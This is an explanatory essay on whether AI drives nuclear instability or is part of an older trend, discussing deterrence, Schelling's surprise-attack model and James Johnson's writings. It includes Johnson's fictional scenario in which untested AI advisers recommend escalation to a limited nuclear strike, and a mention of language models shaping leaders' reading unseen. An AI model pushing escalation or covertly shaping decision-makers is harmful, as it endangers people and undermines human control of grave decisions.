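# Is AI a Cause of Nuclear Instability, or One Part of Wider Technological Change?

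## Nuclear deterrence and strategic stability

Many analysts think artificial intelligence (AI) is one of several technologies that could make nuclear war more likely. The others include better sensors, hypersonic missiles, cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons, several of which militaries had before today's AI systems existed. Some analysts regard AI as a danger in its own right, while others regard it as the latest part of a longer change that would have unsettled the nuclear powers anyway. Both groups use concepts that strategists developed during the Cold War to explain what kept two hostile nuclear states from using their weapons and what might lead them to use them.

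Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) put the total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Russia and the United States own almost 86 per cent of them. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on ballistic missiles at high alert, and nearly all of those are Russian or American. New START, the treaty that limited the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

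### Retaliation and the forces that survive

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation so destructive that no gain could justify it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (2026), US deterrence depends on convincing others that American forces could strike whatever happened. Others must therefore believe that those forces could strike even after an enemy had hit them. A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. Counterforce attacks aim to remove that capability by targeting an enemy's nuclear forces instead of its cities.

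Missiles in underground silos are the easiest target, because they cannot move and an enemy can learn where they are. Concrete no longer protects them well. The Princeton scientist Chyba judged in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability* (2020) that a warhead of several hundred kilotons landing within a hundred metres would destroy a silo however much it was hardened, so a first strike could plausibly destroy most silo-based missiles. Submarines and road-mobile launchers survive by hiding. Acton, a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, observed in his chapter *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (2013) that every nuclear-armed state had at least one of the two, even though mobile missiles are generally less accurate and carry less. Technology that helps an enemy find these launchers can therefore threaten a modern arsenal more than a bigger bomb can.

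How a state deploys a technology matters as much as the technology itself. During the Cold War both superpowers learned to put several independently aimed warheads on one missile. Chyba explains that such a missile in a silo gives the enemy a reason to shoot first, since one or two attacking warheads might destroy many. The same missile on a submarine that the enemy can't find doesn't create that incentive, although it may still make the other side fear an overwhelming attack.

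### Warning, command and the half-hour

Surviving forces are useless without orders, which leaders send through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 consists of the people, sensors, links and procedures through which leaders receive warning and order or withhold nuclear use. The American version comprises some 250 separate systems, by one estimate cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on NC3. It includes early-warning radars, infrared satellites that detect missile launches, hardened communications satellites and airborne command posts. To guard against false alarms, the warning system uses two independent kinds of sensor, such as radar and infrared, before it reports an attack. Kristensen and Korda write that AI now contributes to many NC3 systems around the world, but, given the secrecy, they assume it does so mainly in support work such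 as maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring.

A long-range missile from Russia would reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in perhaps half that time. Detection, assessment, consultation and launch procedures would take up most of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the command of nuclear forces estimates that the president, who alone can authorise a launch, would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide.

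A state that fears losing its missiles on the ground can adopt launch on warning, which means firing them after its sensors detect an incoming attack but before it lands. (The Congressional Research Service calls this "launch under attack", a term others reserve for waiting until warheads have hit.) Critics point out that the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, as Trinkunas and Lin (2026) recount in their *Introduction* to a journal roundtable on emerging technologies, a bear at the perimeter of a base near Duluth, Minnesota, set off alerts across the region. The wrong alarm, the one for the start of a war, sounded at an airfield in Wisconsin, and an officer caught the mistake before interceptors carrying nuclear weapons took off. Defenders of prompt launch reply that a president can always choose to wait, that nobody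 would be likely to mistake ambiguous signals for an all-out attack, and that being able either to launch promptly or to wait strengthens deterrence.

Trinkunas and Lin argue that much of this time pressure comes from some states' reliance on fixed land-based missiles. A country that kept its deterrent on submarines and aircraft could wait for proof of an attack. Part of the ten-minute problem therefore results from old procurement decisions and would exist without any new technology.

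### The fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of how a crisis could turn into a nuclear war that neither side wants. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), he asked whether small fears of attack could multiply as each side worried about the other's worries. The version in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

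In a hypothetical border crisis, two countries, A and B, are in the same position. Schelling's illustrative values for A are as follows, on a scale where peace scores 1 and a war in which both strike at once scores 0. B's values are the same with the roles reversed.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 1 | −0.5 |
| **A strikes** | 0.5 | 0 |

Peace is the best outcome for both, so neither has a reason to attack. Suppose, though, that A thinks there is a probability *p* that B will strike anyway, through panic, error or a false alarm. Waiting is then worth (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−0.5) to A, or 1 − 1.5*p*, and striking is worth (1 − *p*) × 0.5. Waiting is better only while *p* is below one half. More generally, if *h* is both the gain from striking an enemy who waits and the loss from being the one who waited, A holds back as long as *p* < 1 − *h*. If a weapon that made surprise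 more decisive raised *h* from 0.5 to 0.9, A should attack once it put the chance of a strike by B above 10 per cent.

Schelling's calculations did not produce the spiral he was looking for. If both countries calculate coolly and know each other's probabilities, they either both hold back or both attack at once, and reasoning about what each thinks the other thinks doesn't change the result. The spiral appears when fear itself makes a country more likely to attack. Suppose country A moves its mobile missiles out of their garrisons to protect them. Country B sees this as preparation for an attack and puts its bombers on alert. A sees the bombers, grows more nervous and readies more missiles. Each step is defensive but raises the other side's estimate of *p*.

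Governments have taken the early steps of this sequence. Acton cites August 1978, when the United States raised the alert level at five bomber bases and dispersed aircraft from them because two Soviet missile submarines had come unusually close to the East Coast. Such fear has never led to nuclear use. Acton thinks a frightened state would be more likely to fire a few nuclear weapons to scare its opponent into backing down than to attempt the huge disarming strike that Cold War analysts focused on.

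Schelling concluded from the model that A can gain by visibly reducing its own ability to surprise B, because that ability gives B a reason to shoot first. In some cases, A can even gain by paying to improve B's warning system.

### Narrow and wide meanings of stability

Crisis stability is the absence of pressure to use nuclear weapons first during a crisis. Arms race stability is the absence of pressure to build more or new weapons in response to a rival. Most authors combine the two as strategic stability, a condition in which nuclear rivals have no strong incentive to strike first or to escalate to nuclear use.

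Acton treats the two components as one phenomenon on different timescales. A state that fears a first strike can use its weapons within minutes, raise its alert level within hours or days, redeploy existing weapons within months, or build new ones over years. In 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev redeployed existing missiles to Cuba. He had learned that Washington had examined a plan for a first strike the previous summer, and this appears to have been part of his reason.

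Scholars disagree about what strategic stability means beyond this core. The historian Gavin (2026) concluded in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* that no clear definition has ever emerged. Acton reports that the American arms control negotiator Edward Warner distinguished three usages. The narrowest is the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build up a nuclear force. A wider one is the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and the widest is peaceful and harmonious relations in general. Acton's own definition is narrower than all three, counting only what a state does out of concern that an adversary might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. Chyba's is broader than Acton's because it also requires a stable situation to be robust against escalation by mistake, false information or a breakdown in command. Governments also define the term differently,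 and the PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), a chapter on national interpretations, adopts Warner's narrowest sense as its baseline.

Because of these different definitions, people can disagree about AI even when they agree about the facts. Suppose drones guided by AI rout the army of a nuclear-armed state, and its leaders explode a nuclear weapon to halt the advance. By Chyba's definition, crisis stability has failed partly because of AI, but by Acton's it has not failed, because the leaders acted to avoid a conventional defeat and had no nuclear strike to fear. Acton separates the two problems because they need different remedies, and a measure that helps with one can worsen the other. Better-protected forces and crisis hotlines reduce the fear of a first strike, whereas the losing army needs a better conventional balance. The claim that AI "undermines strategic stability"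 is therefore unclear unless it specifies which kind of stability it means.

### Three routes to instability

New technology of any kind can upset stability by threatening retaliatory forces, by reducing the time for decisions or distorting them, or by making nuclear and conventional war harder to tell apart. Trinkunas and Lin's survey includes all three, and the model of A and B helps to distinguish them.

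A threat to retaliatory forces raises *h*, the advantage of going first. Wide surveillance combined with fast, precise weapons could put mobile missiles and submarines at some additional risk, and a cyberattack could in principle cut them off from their commanders. Trinkunas and Lin add that an attacker using only non-nuclear means might expect the victim to hesitate before responding with nuclear weapons, which makes an attack more tempting. The threatened country is likely to take precautions that are themselves dangerous, such as adopting launch on warning, lowering its threshold for nuclear use, or authorising officers in the field to fire without further orders. A perceived threat can have the same effect as a real one. Chyba expects that even an imperfect system for tracking mobile missiles would be destabilising, because the countries that felt targeted would plan for the worst.

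Pressure on decisions affects stability through *p*, the estimated chance that the other side is about to strike. A fast weapon leaves less time to check a warning. Jamming or corrupting a warning satellite leaves leaders unsure whether an attack is under way, and too much data can make the important signal hard to find. People under severe time pressure rely on mental shortcuts, and Trinkunas and Lin consider the loss of decision time harmful to stability in itself.

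The third route is commingling, the use of the same equipment for both conventional and nuclear war. Chyba takes an example from Acton's work. In a conventional war over East Asia, China might attack American early-warning satellites so that its conventional missiles could get past US defences. Because those satellites are also used to detect nuclear attacks, officers in Washington could mistake their loss for the start of a nuclear strike, and *p* would jump even though China had not intended one.

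Technology can also strengthen nuclear stability. Surveillance satellites can give leaders more time to understand a crisis, good network security keeps orders getting through, and precise conventional missiles offer a way to respond without using nuclear weapons. Trinkunas and Lin note that the cyber, space and hypersonic weapons used in the war in Ukraine have so far not contributed to nuclear escalation. However, this is only one war, it was still under way when they wrote, and their contributors remain pessimistic about the short to medium term.

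### The technologies in dispute

Six technologies recur in the debate. The descriptions of hypersonic and directed-energy weapons below follow the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on emerging technologies, and the description of quantum technology follows its *Defense Primer* (2026) on that subject.

- **AI:** computer systems that do work otherwise requiring human perception or judgement, such as picking out a missile launcher in a satellite image, though definitions differ.
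- **Cyber weapons:** code that spies on, corrupts or disables an opponent's computer systems.
- **Hypersonic weapons:** missiles that fly at five times the speed of sound or more and can manoeuvre on the way to the target.
- **Anti-satellite weapons:** missiles, lasers, jammers and other means of destroying or disabling satellites.
- **Directed-energy weapons:** lasers, high-powered microwaves and other devices that do damage with concentrated electromagnetic energy.
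- **Quantum technology:** sensors, computers and communication links that exploit quantum physics, still immature for most uses.

These technologies are seldom used alone. To destroy a mobile missile, an attacker needs satellites to photograph the roads, software to find the launcher in the pictures within minutes, and a weapon that arrives before the launcher has moved. Chyba's scenario combines surveillance satellites, AI and hypersonic missiles, and the defender responds with cyber and anti-satellite weapons. If such a combination pushed two frightened countries into a nuclear exchange, it is unclear which part, if any, would be to blame.

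## The argument that AI is a manifestation of an older trend

One answer is that AI continued a dangerous change that other technologies had already begun. James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy then at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, gave this answer in a US Air Force journal. His paper, *Artificial Intelligence: A Threat to Strategic Stability* (2020), described military AI as a "natural manifestation" of an established trend "rather than the cause or origin" of it.

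The argument has three premises:

1. Warfare has become faster, leaders have less time to decide, and nuclear and conventional systems have become more mixed. All this happened as part of the computer revolution, which brought better remote sensing, data processing, acoustic sensors, communications and cyber weapons.
2. These trends do not depend on AI and would probably have occurred without it.
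3. AI in isolation is unlikely to change the strategic balance. It works by reinforcing the destabilising effects of other advanced weapons.

Johnson concludes that AI is a force multiplier, the military term for something that makes other forces more effective. He thinks the trend is dangerous because faster warfare and commingling could lead states to adopt launch on warning or similar postures.

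He wrote partly to counter exaggerated fears. In another 2020 article, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare*, he blames popular misconceptions largely on science fiction, above all on Skynet, the computer system in *The Terminator*.

### Would the trend have happened without AI?

The first two premises are plausible, and part of the trend is older than Johnson's account requires. Long-range missiles cut warning times to about half an hour early in the Cold War. Commingling often results more from procurement decisions than from advances in computing, as when a government buys one satellite to watch for both nuclear and conventional missiles. For the "manifestation" sentence, Johnson cites a 2017 article by Hans Kristensen and two colleagues about a new fuze on American nuclear warheads, which they thought was undermining strategic stability. A fuze is not AI, so the example supports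 his view that the danger can grow without AI.

AI was itself part of the computer revolution, which complicates the argument. Johnson mentions in a note that air defence systems have used a form of AI to recognise targets since the 1970s. If that counts, AI has been speeding up warfare for about fifty years, and it is harder to say what the trend would have looked like without AI.

A larger problem is that Johnson writes "cause or origin" as if the two were the same. His premises support the claim that AI did not start the trend, but AI could still be a cause of the level the trend has reached.

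In the model of countries A and B, A holds back as long as *p*, its estimate of the chance that B will strike, is below 1 − *h*, where *h* is the advantage of going first. Suppose that satellites and precise missiles raised *h* from 0.2 to 0.5 over several decades, and that AI which finds mobile launchers in satellite pictures then raised it to 0.7. AI accounts for less than half of the increase, which began before it. If A puts *p* at 0.4 in a crisis, it waits when *h* is 0.5, because 0.4 is below 0.5, but attacks when *h* is 0.7, because 0.4 is above 0.3. The older technologies brought A close to attacking, but it would not have attacked without AI.

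These numbers are invented, and AI's real contribution to *h* could be negligible. But Johnson's second premise doesn't address that, because it is about whether the trend would exist without AI, not how far it would have gone. If by "cause" he means only "origin", his conclusion follows but is modest.

### AI in isolation

Johnson (2019) had made the third premise a year earlier in *Artificial Intelligence & Future Warfare*, writing that AI in isolation had few genuinely strategic effects, but only "at its current development stage". He compared AI to electricity, radio and radar more than to a weapon. In 2020 he predicted that AI in isolation was unlikely to be a "game changer", and noted that most experts thought AI with human-like breadth was at least several decades away. AI has since progressed much faster than that forecast implied, so what was true of AI in 2020 may not be true today.

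Even if AI still has little effect in isolation, the same is true of the other technologies in dispute. Hypersonic missiles depend on reconnaissance and command systems, which Johnson himself reports have lagged behind the missiles, and a surveillance satellite doesn't destroy anything itself. If having little effect in isolation meant that a technology was not a cause, none of these technologies would be a cause, and the danger they create together would have no technological cause. Radar also does little without aircraft, guns or missiles, but few historians would say that it had no effect on air warfare.

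A force multiplier can also strengthen systems that make nuclear war less likely. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, suggested that AI could make early warning more reliable, especially in countries without the advanced satellites and radars of the United States and Russia. China, for example, might become better at telling a conventional attack from a nuclear one. The claim that AI is a force multiplier is therefore not enough reason to expect it to make nuclear war more likely rather than less. Johnson's pessimism in 2020 also rests on the claims that military AI is spreading quickly, that nuclear powers are competing for it, and that some of its own characteristics are dangerous.

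### Three meanings of "manifestation"

The word "manifestation" can mean a symptom, an instance or a product, and the conclusion depends on which of these Johnson has in mind.

A symptom reveals a problem without adding to it. If AI were only a symptom of faster warfare, armed forces could give it up without changing the risk of nuclear war. Johnson can't mean this, because calling AI a force multiplier implies that it adds to the problem.

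If AI is an instance of the older trend, it is one of the technologies that make up that trend, and it would account for a share of the danger alongside sensors, cyber weapons and hypersonic missiles. Giving up AI would remove that share and leave the rest. This reading fits Johnson's remark that the strategic effects of military AI "are not unique or exclusive to this technology".

A product of a trend can have effects of its own. Superpower rivalry led to multiple-warhead missiles in silos, for example, and these made a first strike more tempting. If AI is likewise a product of a trend, it can still be a cause of instability. But the technology is mostly not a product of the trend Johnson describes, although its military uses may be. In 2019 he listed the drivers of progress in AI as faster computers, larger datasets, better machine-learning methods and, "above all", commercial investment.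 Companies were not making that investment to speed up warfare.

Johnson's conclusion favours the two readings on which AI does harm. In the "manifestation" passage, he attributes the pressure to adopt destabilising launch postures to the older trend. At the end of the article, he lists the same pressure, along with pressure to abandon promises not to use nuclear weapons first, among the most significant escalatory risks "caused by AI". Both statements can be true if AI is part of the trend, or a product of it that passes on the trend's effects, but not if AI is only a symptom.

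### Can AI also be "inherently destabilizing"?

The article's title calls AI a threat to strategic stability, and on the page before the "manifestation" sentence Johnson refers to AI's "inherently destabilizing characteristics". Both can be consistent with seeing AI as a manifestation of an older trend. Petrol is inherently flammable but doesn't start a fire until something lights it. Similarly, AI could have features that make an existing rivalry more dangerous without having created the rivalry or the weapons.

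The features he lists are greater speed, vulnerability to cyberattack and a lack of explainability, meaning that people can't work out why a system reached its answer. Greater speed continues the trend that Johnson says began without AI, and all networked computers are vulnerable to cyberattack. The lack of explainability is different because engineers could in principle trace a decision by older software through rules that somebody had written, whereas a machine-learning system derives its own patterns from data, often in a form that nobody can read. If an early-warning system misread a satellite image for reasons its operators could not discover, that would be a new problem introduced by this kind of AI, rather than an example of faster warfare or commingling.

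The article therefore supports the claim that AI did not begin the trend, though AI can still be a threat. It undermines the stronger claim that AI is *only* a continuation of what came before, which can't be true if AI has dangerous features that earlier technology lacked.

Someone who stressed continuity could reply that computers produced dangerous advice long before machine learning. In his other 2020 article, Johnson describes VRYAN, a Cold War computer program meant to warn Soviet leaders of an American first strike. Its input data was often biased, and its output increased the Kremlin's fear that Washington was seeking the ability to strike first. A computer can therefore raise one side's estimate of *p* without modern AI. However, analysts could in principle have found VRYAN's bias by examining the data and the rules, which is much harder with a system that can't be explained.

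### Perception and rivalry

In the 2020 article, Johnson also thinks that AI's effect on stability will depend as much on what states believe it can do as on what it can actually do. For example, experts disagree about whether drone swarms could ever track missile submarines, but he expects that the mere belief that they could will create distrust.

A belief about AI can spread without a working system behind it, which makes it harder to argue that AI does little in isolation. According to Johnson's 2021 article, Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often citing outdated or inaccurate projections. If that belief led China to put its missiles on higher alert, AI would have contributed to the danger through its reputation alone. Johnson also gives a theoretical reason to emphasize belief, arguing that technology affects the causes of war through politics and psychology,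 and that it changes escalation only to the extent that it changes how states expect their adversaries to perform in battle.

Johnson's real-world example is less convincing. In 2016 China seized an American underwater drone, calling it a hazard to shipping, and the United States replied that the drone had sovereign immunity. Johnson treats the incident as a sign of how ambiguity about new technology could lead to inadvertent escalation. But the dispute was about the drone's legal status, not anything AI did, and it ended peacefully when China returned the drone after several days of argument.

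The other theme is rivalry among several nuclear powers. Johnson expects competition, especially between China and the United States, to tempt governments to deploy AI before they have tested it properly. He considers the premature use of unreliable AI in the nuclear field the most pressing risk. This part of the argument depends on AI having some dangers of its own, which rivalry makes worse, whereas elsewhere AI is treated as worsening the dangers of other weapons.

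*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, makes the related argument that psychology and the behaviour of organisations will shape AI's effect on nuclear risk more than the technology itself will. It also argues that countries confident in their second-strike capability are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI. The same software could therefore be dangerous in one country's arsenal but not in another's.

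### How Johnson's claim changed after 2020

In his later work, Johnson mostly kept the argument that AI is part of an older trend, but gave AI a more active role. In a 2021 blog post, *In the AI age, the world must work together*, he calls AI a "manifestation and amplifier" of the trend and no longer adds "rather than the cause or origin". An amplifier has little effect alone but enlarges the effect of something else, so the new wording rules out reading AI as a mere symptom.

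In the academic article of October 2021, Johnson still places AI within a wider "information revolution" in military affairs, but he argues that it is creating new rungs on the escalation ladder. The ladder is an image from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn, who divided the path from a minor crisis to all-out nuclear war into 44 steps. Johnson thinks AI could also provide shortcuts between rungs and make it easier for one state to misjudge which rung another is on. This is a larger role than he gave AI in 2020, since an amplifier in the strict sense would only make the existing ladder easier to climb.

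Johnson (2022), in *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, asked how far AI departs from the automation that nuclear forces have used for decades, and said that nobody could yet answer fully. He repeated that AI by itself was unlikely to be a game changer, and expected it to have little material effect on nuclear command and control. AI Frontiers' sceptical article *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* quotes a sentence almost identical to this last prediction to support its view that militaries are not adopting AI for nuclear decisions.

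But Johnson's 2022 article also describes a fictional war in which AI influences a nuclear decision without controlling any weapon. A Taiwanese coast guard boat collides with a Chinese robotic vessel and sinks it. China and the United States have each rushed an AI adviser into service, the American one before testing was complete. The American system interprets Chinese movements as a major threat and recommends a show of force, so the White House sends a bomber. The Chinese system warns of an American attack and recommends striking first with conventional weapons. Eighty-five minutes after the collision, the American system recommends a limited nuclear strike. Human leaders authorise the exchange, and afterwards nobody can reconstruct why the systems gave the advice they did. This is the spiral Schelling looked for, except that software raises each side's estimate of *p*. Johnson ends the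 story by asking whether AI caused the war, but does not answer.

At a seminar on his book *AI and the Bomb* (2023), James Johnson said he expected AI tools to influence every stage of decision-making whether or not a person was "in the loop", according to NTI's *Dr. James Johnson on How AI is Transforming Nuclear Deterrence*. He added that AI could reduce nuclear risks, for instance by making human error less likely.

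Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, retold the story, moving its date to 2030. He wrote that AI-enabled weapons accelerate "a pre-existing trend" towards speed, precision and complexity, and amplify existing routes to nuclear use. He also thought they would bring new risks of misperception, partly because people and machines reason differently. But he warned against treating AI as magic, since new military technology has usually proved less revolutionary than people expected.

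By 2025 Johnson had largely left the older trend out of his account of escalation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, a policy note for an international commission on military AI, Johnson (2025) stated that AI "significantly alters" strategic stability. His audience may partly explain the change, since the commission's subject was AI and not military technology in general. He also came close to answering the question he had left open in 2022. He wrote that a collision like the one in the story might traditionally have led to diplomatic trouble or limited military posturing, but that AI on both sides "fundamentally alters the trajectory of events".

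The story is weak evidence about real wars, because Johnson decided what would happen in it with and without AI. He acknowledged in 2024 that such scenarios rest on hypotheses that nobody can falsify. The 2025 note is still compatible with the 2020 argument, because the argument is about a trend that took decades and the note's story is about a single war. AI may have done little to start the trend and still be the reason that a particular crisis ends in nuclear use.

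## Where AI ends and other technology begins

Whether AI or some other technology is to blame for a danger depends partly on what people count as AI. In November 2015, in a supposedly accidental leak, Russian television showed a slide about a nuclear-powered underwater drone called Status-6, now known as Poseidon. It would cross the ocean and detonate an enormous nuclear warhead on the American coast. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a RAND Corporation study, calls the drone a concrete application of AI, because communication under water is difficult and the drone would have to evade defences by itself. Chyba groups stealthy autonomous weapons with hypersonic missiles, as weapons that an adversary might think suited to a first strike, and lists AI separately. If the drone made a crisis worse, AI would be to blame under Geist and Lohn's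 classification, and a type of weapon would be to blame under Chyba's.

### What counts as an emerging technology

Chyba calls a technology "new" if no country's military has yet openly deployed it on a significant scale, so that its effects on strategic stability are still mostly in the future. This definition excludes America's existing defences against long-range missiles, even though a much larger version could have serious consequences. It includes cyber weapons, which states have already used, because Chyba thinks nobody has yet seen their greatest potential impact in war. Trinkunas and Lin adopt his definition for what they call emerging technologies.

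*Science & Technology Trends 2020-2040*, a report by NATO's science organisation (Reding and Eaton, 2020), defines an emerging technology as one expected to mature between 2020 and 2040 that either is not yet in wide use or has unclear effects on the alliance's defence and security. Favaro (2021) shortened the period to 2020–2030 in *Weapons of Mass Distortion*, a study of nuclear crises. She also complained that the term is "excessively broad", which makes it hard for policymakers to decide which risks to focus on.

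The same weapon can fit one definition and not the other. Russia has used hypersonic missiles in Ukraine, so they are arguably no longer new in Chyba's sense. But Trinkunas and Lin write that the effects of the advanced weapons used in that war are still uncertain, which would keep hypersonic missiles in NATO's category. AI could also end up fitting only NATO's definition as more armed forces deploy it.

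Reding and Eaton, whose report supplied NATO's definition, also define a "disruptive" technology as one they expect to have a major effect, whether or not it is emerging. They class AI, hypersonics and space technology as mainly disruptive rather than emergent, because these build on long histories of development. They reserve "emergent" for quantum technology, biotechnology and new materials.

Official technology lists also differ. According to NATO's *Innovation and technology* (updated November 2026), the alliance started with seven areas in 2019, later added three and dropped one. Lopez (2025), in *War Department narrows technology development focus to half dozen areas*, reported an American list of six: "applied AI", hypersonics, directed energy, quantum technology, biomanufacturing and logistics. Neither list has a separate entry for cyber weapons, which are central to the debate about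 nuclear stability.

### Comparing a part with the whole

All these lists include AI, so if AI made a crisis worse, an emerging technology did too. Asking whether the danger comes from AI or from emerging technology therefore makes sense only if "emerging technology" means the rest of the group, such as hypersonic missiles, cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons.

AI is hard to separate from the other technologies on NATO's list. NATO lists autonomy separately, but Reding and Eaton expect AI to allow autonomous systems to make more sophisticated decisions. They also think that disruption will come mostly from combinations of technologies, and they name six that they expect to be highly influential. Three of the six combine AI and data with a third technology (autonomy, biotechnology or new materials), so removing AI from the list would also remove half of these combinations.

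Some analysts don't try to separate AI from other technologies. *Critical Technology Areas Part 2* (Giordano, 2025) attributes shorter decision times in future wars to the convergence of technologies. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, described AI in 2020 as the "synthesizing enabler" of a suite of technologies that also includes drones and 3D printing. On that view, AI is one of these technologies and also makes the others work together.

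### Kinds of AI

Geist and Lohn define AI broadly as machines that accomplish tasks that once required human effort or that people considered impossible. Michael Horowitz uses a similar definition in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, covering tasks that people used to believe required human intelligence. Both definitions include systems that work in very different ways.

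Rule-based automation follows instructions that a programmer wrote, such as "if two sensors both detect a launch, sound the alarm". In machine learning, the program finds patterns in data. Engineers might give it thousands of satellite pictures, labelled to show which ones contain a missile launcher, and it would adjust itself until it could sort new pictures correctly. Language models are machine-learning systems trained on huge amounts of text, and they can summarise reports, answer questions and write computer code. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not be limited to particular tasks. Horowitz describes it as AI that could follow broad instructions and design its own algorithms to solve new problems, and he leaves it out of his analysis.

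These systems could affect nuclear stability in different ways. In the model of countries A and B, software that finds mobile launchers in pictures raises *h*, the advantage of striking first. A language model that drafts an intelligence summary could raise *p*, a country's estimate of the chance that the other side will strike, even if it were not connected to a nuclear system. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, thinks that language models may be the more immediate and underestimated risk because they could influence leaders this way without the leaders knowing that AI had shaped what they were reading. He also accepts that some of AI's incremental effects might not differ much from those of earlier technology. Whether AI makes nuclear war more likely could therefore depend on the kind of AI.

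### The AI effect

People tend to stop calling a system AI once it works. Stanford University's AI100 study described this "AI effect" in 2016, explaining that as people get used to a technology, the name moves to newer technology. Horowitz notes that scholars once thought a computer able to beat people at checkers or chess would be intelligent, but when computers did so, people came to see it as mere programming. The same then happened with Go.

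NATO's list of emerging technologies has changed in a similar way. In February 2023 the alliance removed data from the list because it had become a normal part of NATO's work. Wilton Park's *Science and technology trends* (2025), a report on a NATO workshop, attributes the removal to maturity. A technology can therefore stop being classed as AI or as emerging because it has succeeded.

The AI effect also leads people to leave older automation out of the history of AI. Horowitz writes that AI was not involved in the Soviet false alarm of 1983, or in Perimeter, a Soviet system that could pass on launch authority if the General Staff did not respond. That is correct if AI means machine learning. But people used to think that recognising a missile attack required human judgement, so the Soviet warning computer arguably fits Horowitz's own definition of AI, and he refers elsewhere in the article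 to "rule-based AI systems". The US military was also trying to use AI for nuclear targeting in the 1980s, in a project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment.

The amount of evidence available depends on whether older automation counts as AI. Horowitz thinks it is too early to assess empirically how AI affects strategic stability, because states have only begun to integrate it into their nuclear systems. He also notes that much of the nuclear infrastructure has been automated since the 1960s. If that automation counts as AI, there are about sixty years of evidence, which include false alarms but also decades of operation without an accidental nuclear war.

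The AI effect could also distort future judgements. If software became good at finding mobile launchers, people might start calling it image processing rather than AI, and blame the resulting danger on satellites.

### A general-purpose technology

Chyba calls AI an enabling technology, which he defines as a technology that is not itself a weapon but has broad implications across military and intelligence work. The NATO Science & Technology Organization's *NATO Chief Scientist Report* (2022) on AI calls it a "general-purpose technology" and treats this as setting AI apart from everything else on NATO's list. Chyba, by contrast, also counts biotechnology and quantum computing as enabling technologies.

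*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz found that scholars tend to avoid calling competition over AI as a whole an "arms race", mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a specific weapon. But they accept that this competition could include an arms race in military applications.

AI's effect on stability is hard to isolate because AI, like electricity, is a general-purpose technology that works inside other systems. Nobody can give a single figure for electricity's effect on warfare, because it powers radios, radars, factories and the lights in barracks. Chyba expects AI's effect on stability to vary widely by application.

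AI's contribution can also disappear when the technology it relies on fails. In 2017 RAND asked a workshop of nuclear and AI specialists, including American officials, how they would stop an adversary from using AI to find their country's nuclear forces. They suggested attacking the sensors and the communications network instead of the AI. If that worked, the AI would be intact but useless, so it would be as reasonable to attribute the threat to the sensors as to the AI.

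Secrecy makes it harder to work out AI's share of the danger. Chyba points out that a country has to test a missile defence system where rivals can observe it, whereas its advances in AI could stay hidden until it used them, and perhaps even afterwards. A rival that saw new surveillance satellites would have to guess how good the software behind them was, and so would an analyst.

Narrower questions are easier to answer. Historians can study how the telegraph changed military command without first working out how electricity changed war. Similarly, researchers could in principle estimate how much a particular launcher-finding program raises *h* by comparing how many launchers analysts find with and without it.

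### Four hard cases

If four systems each contributed to a nuclear crisis, how many of them counted as AI would depend on the definition. A narrow definition covers only systems that learned from data, while a wide one covers any machine that does work that once required human effort or judgement.

| System | Blame under the narrow definition | Blame under the wide definition |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s warning computer | Older automation | AI |
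| Drone swarm flying by fixed rules | Drones | AI and drones |
| Hypersonic glide vehicle that corrects its own course | Hypersonic weapons | AI and hypersonic weapons |
| Cyberattack prepared with a language model | AI for the preparation, cyber weapons for the rest | AI at both stages |

A warning computer that compares sensor readings with rules written by a programmer is AI in the wide sense but not the narrow one. Under the narrow definition, a false alarm from this computer supports Johnson's view that the dangerous trend began without AI. Under the wide definition, the false alarm is an early failure of AI and counts against that view, as do the air defence systems of the 1970s.

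Reding and Eaton wrote in 2020 that autonomous systems had so far been quite limited, relying on fixed rules and some direct human control. Drones can fly as a swarm by following such rules, for example by each keeping a set distance from its neighbours. If engineers add software that has learned to recognise missile launchers, the swarm then counts as AI under both definitions, although the aircraft are the same. The narrow definition marks a difference that matters for stability here, because the new swarm can search for launchers without a person watching the video.

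A glide vehicle is a weapon that a rocket carries into the upper atmosphere, from where it glides to its target. Its computer could correct its course using equations that engineers wrote, without any machine learning. The guidance is still AI in the wide sense, because steering an aircraft once required a pilot.

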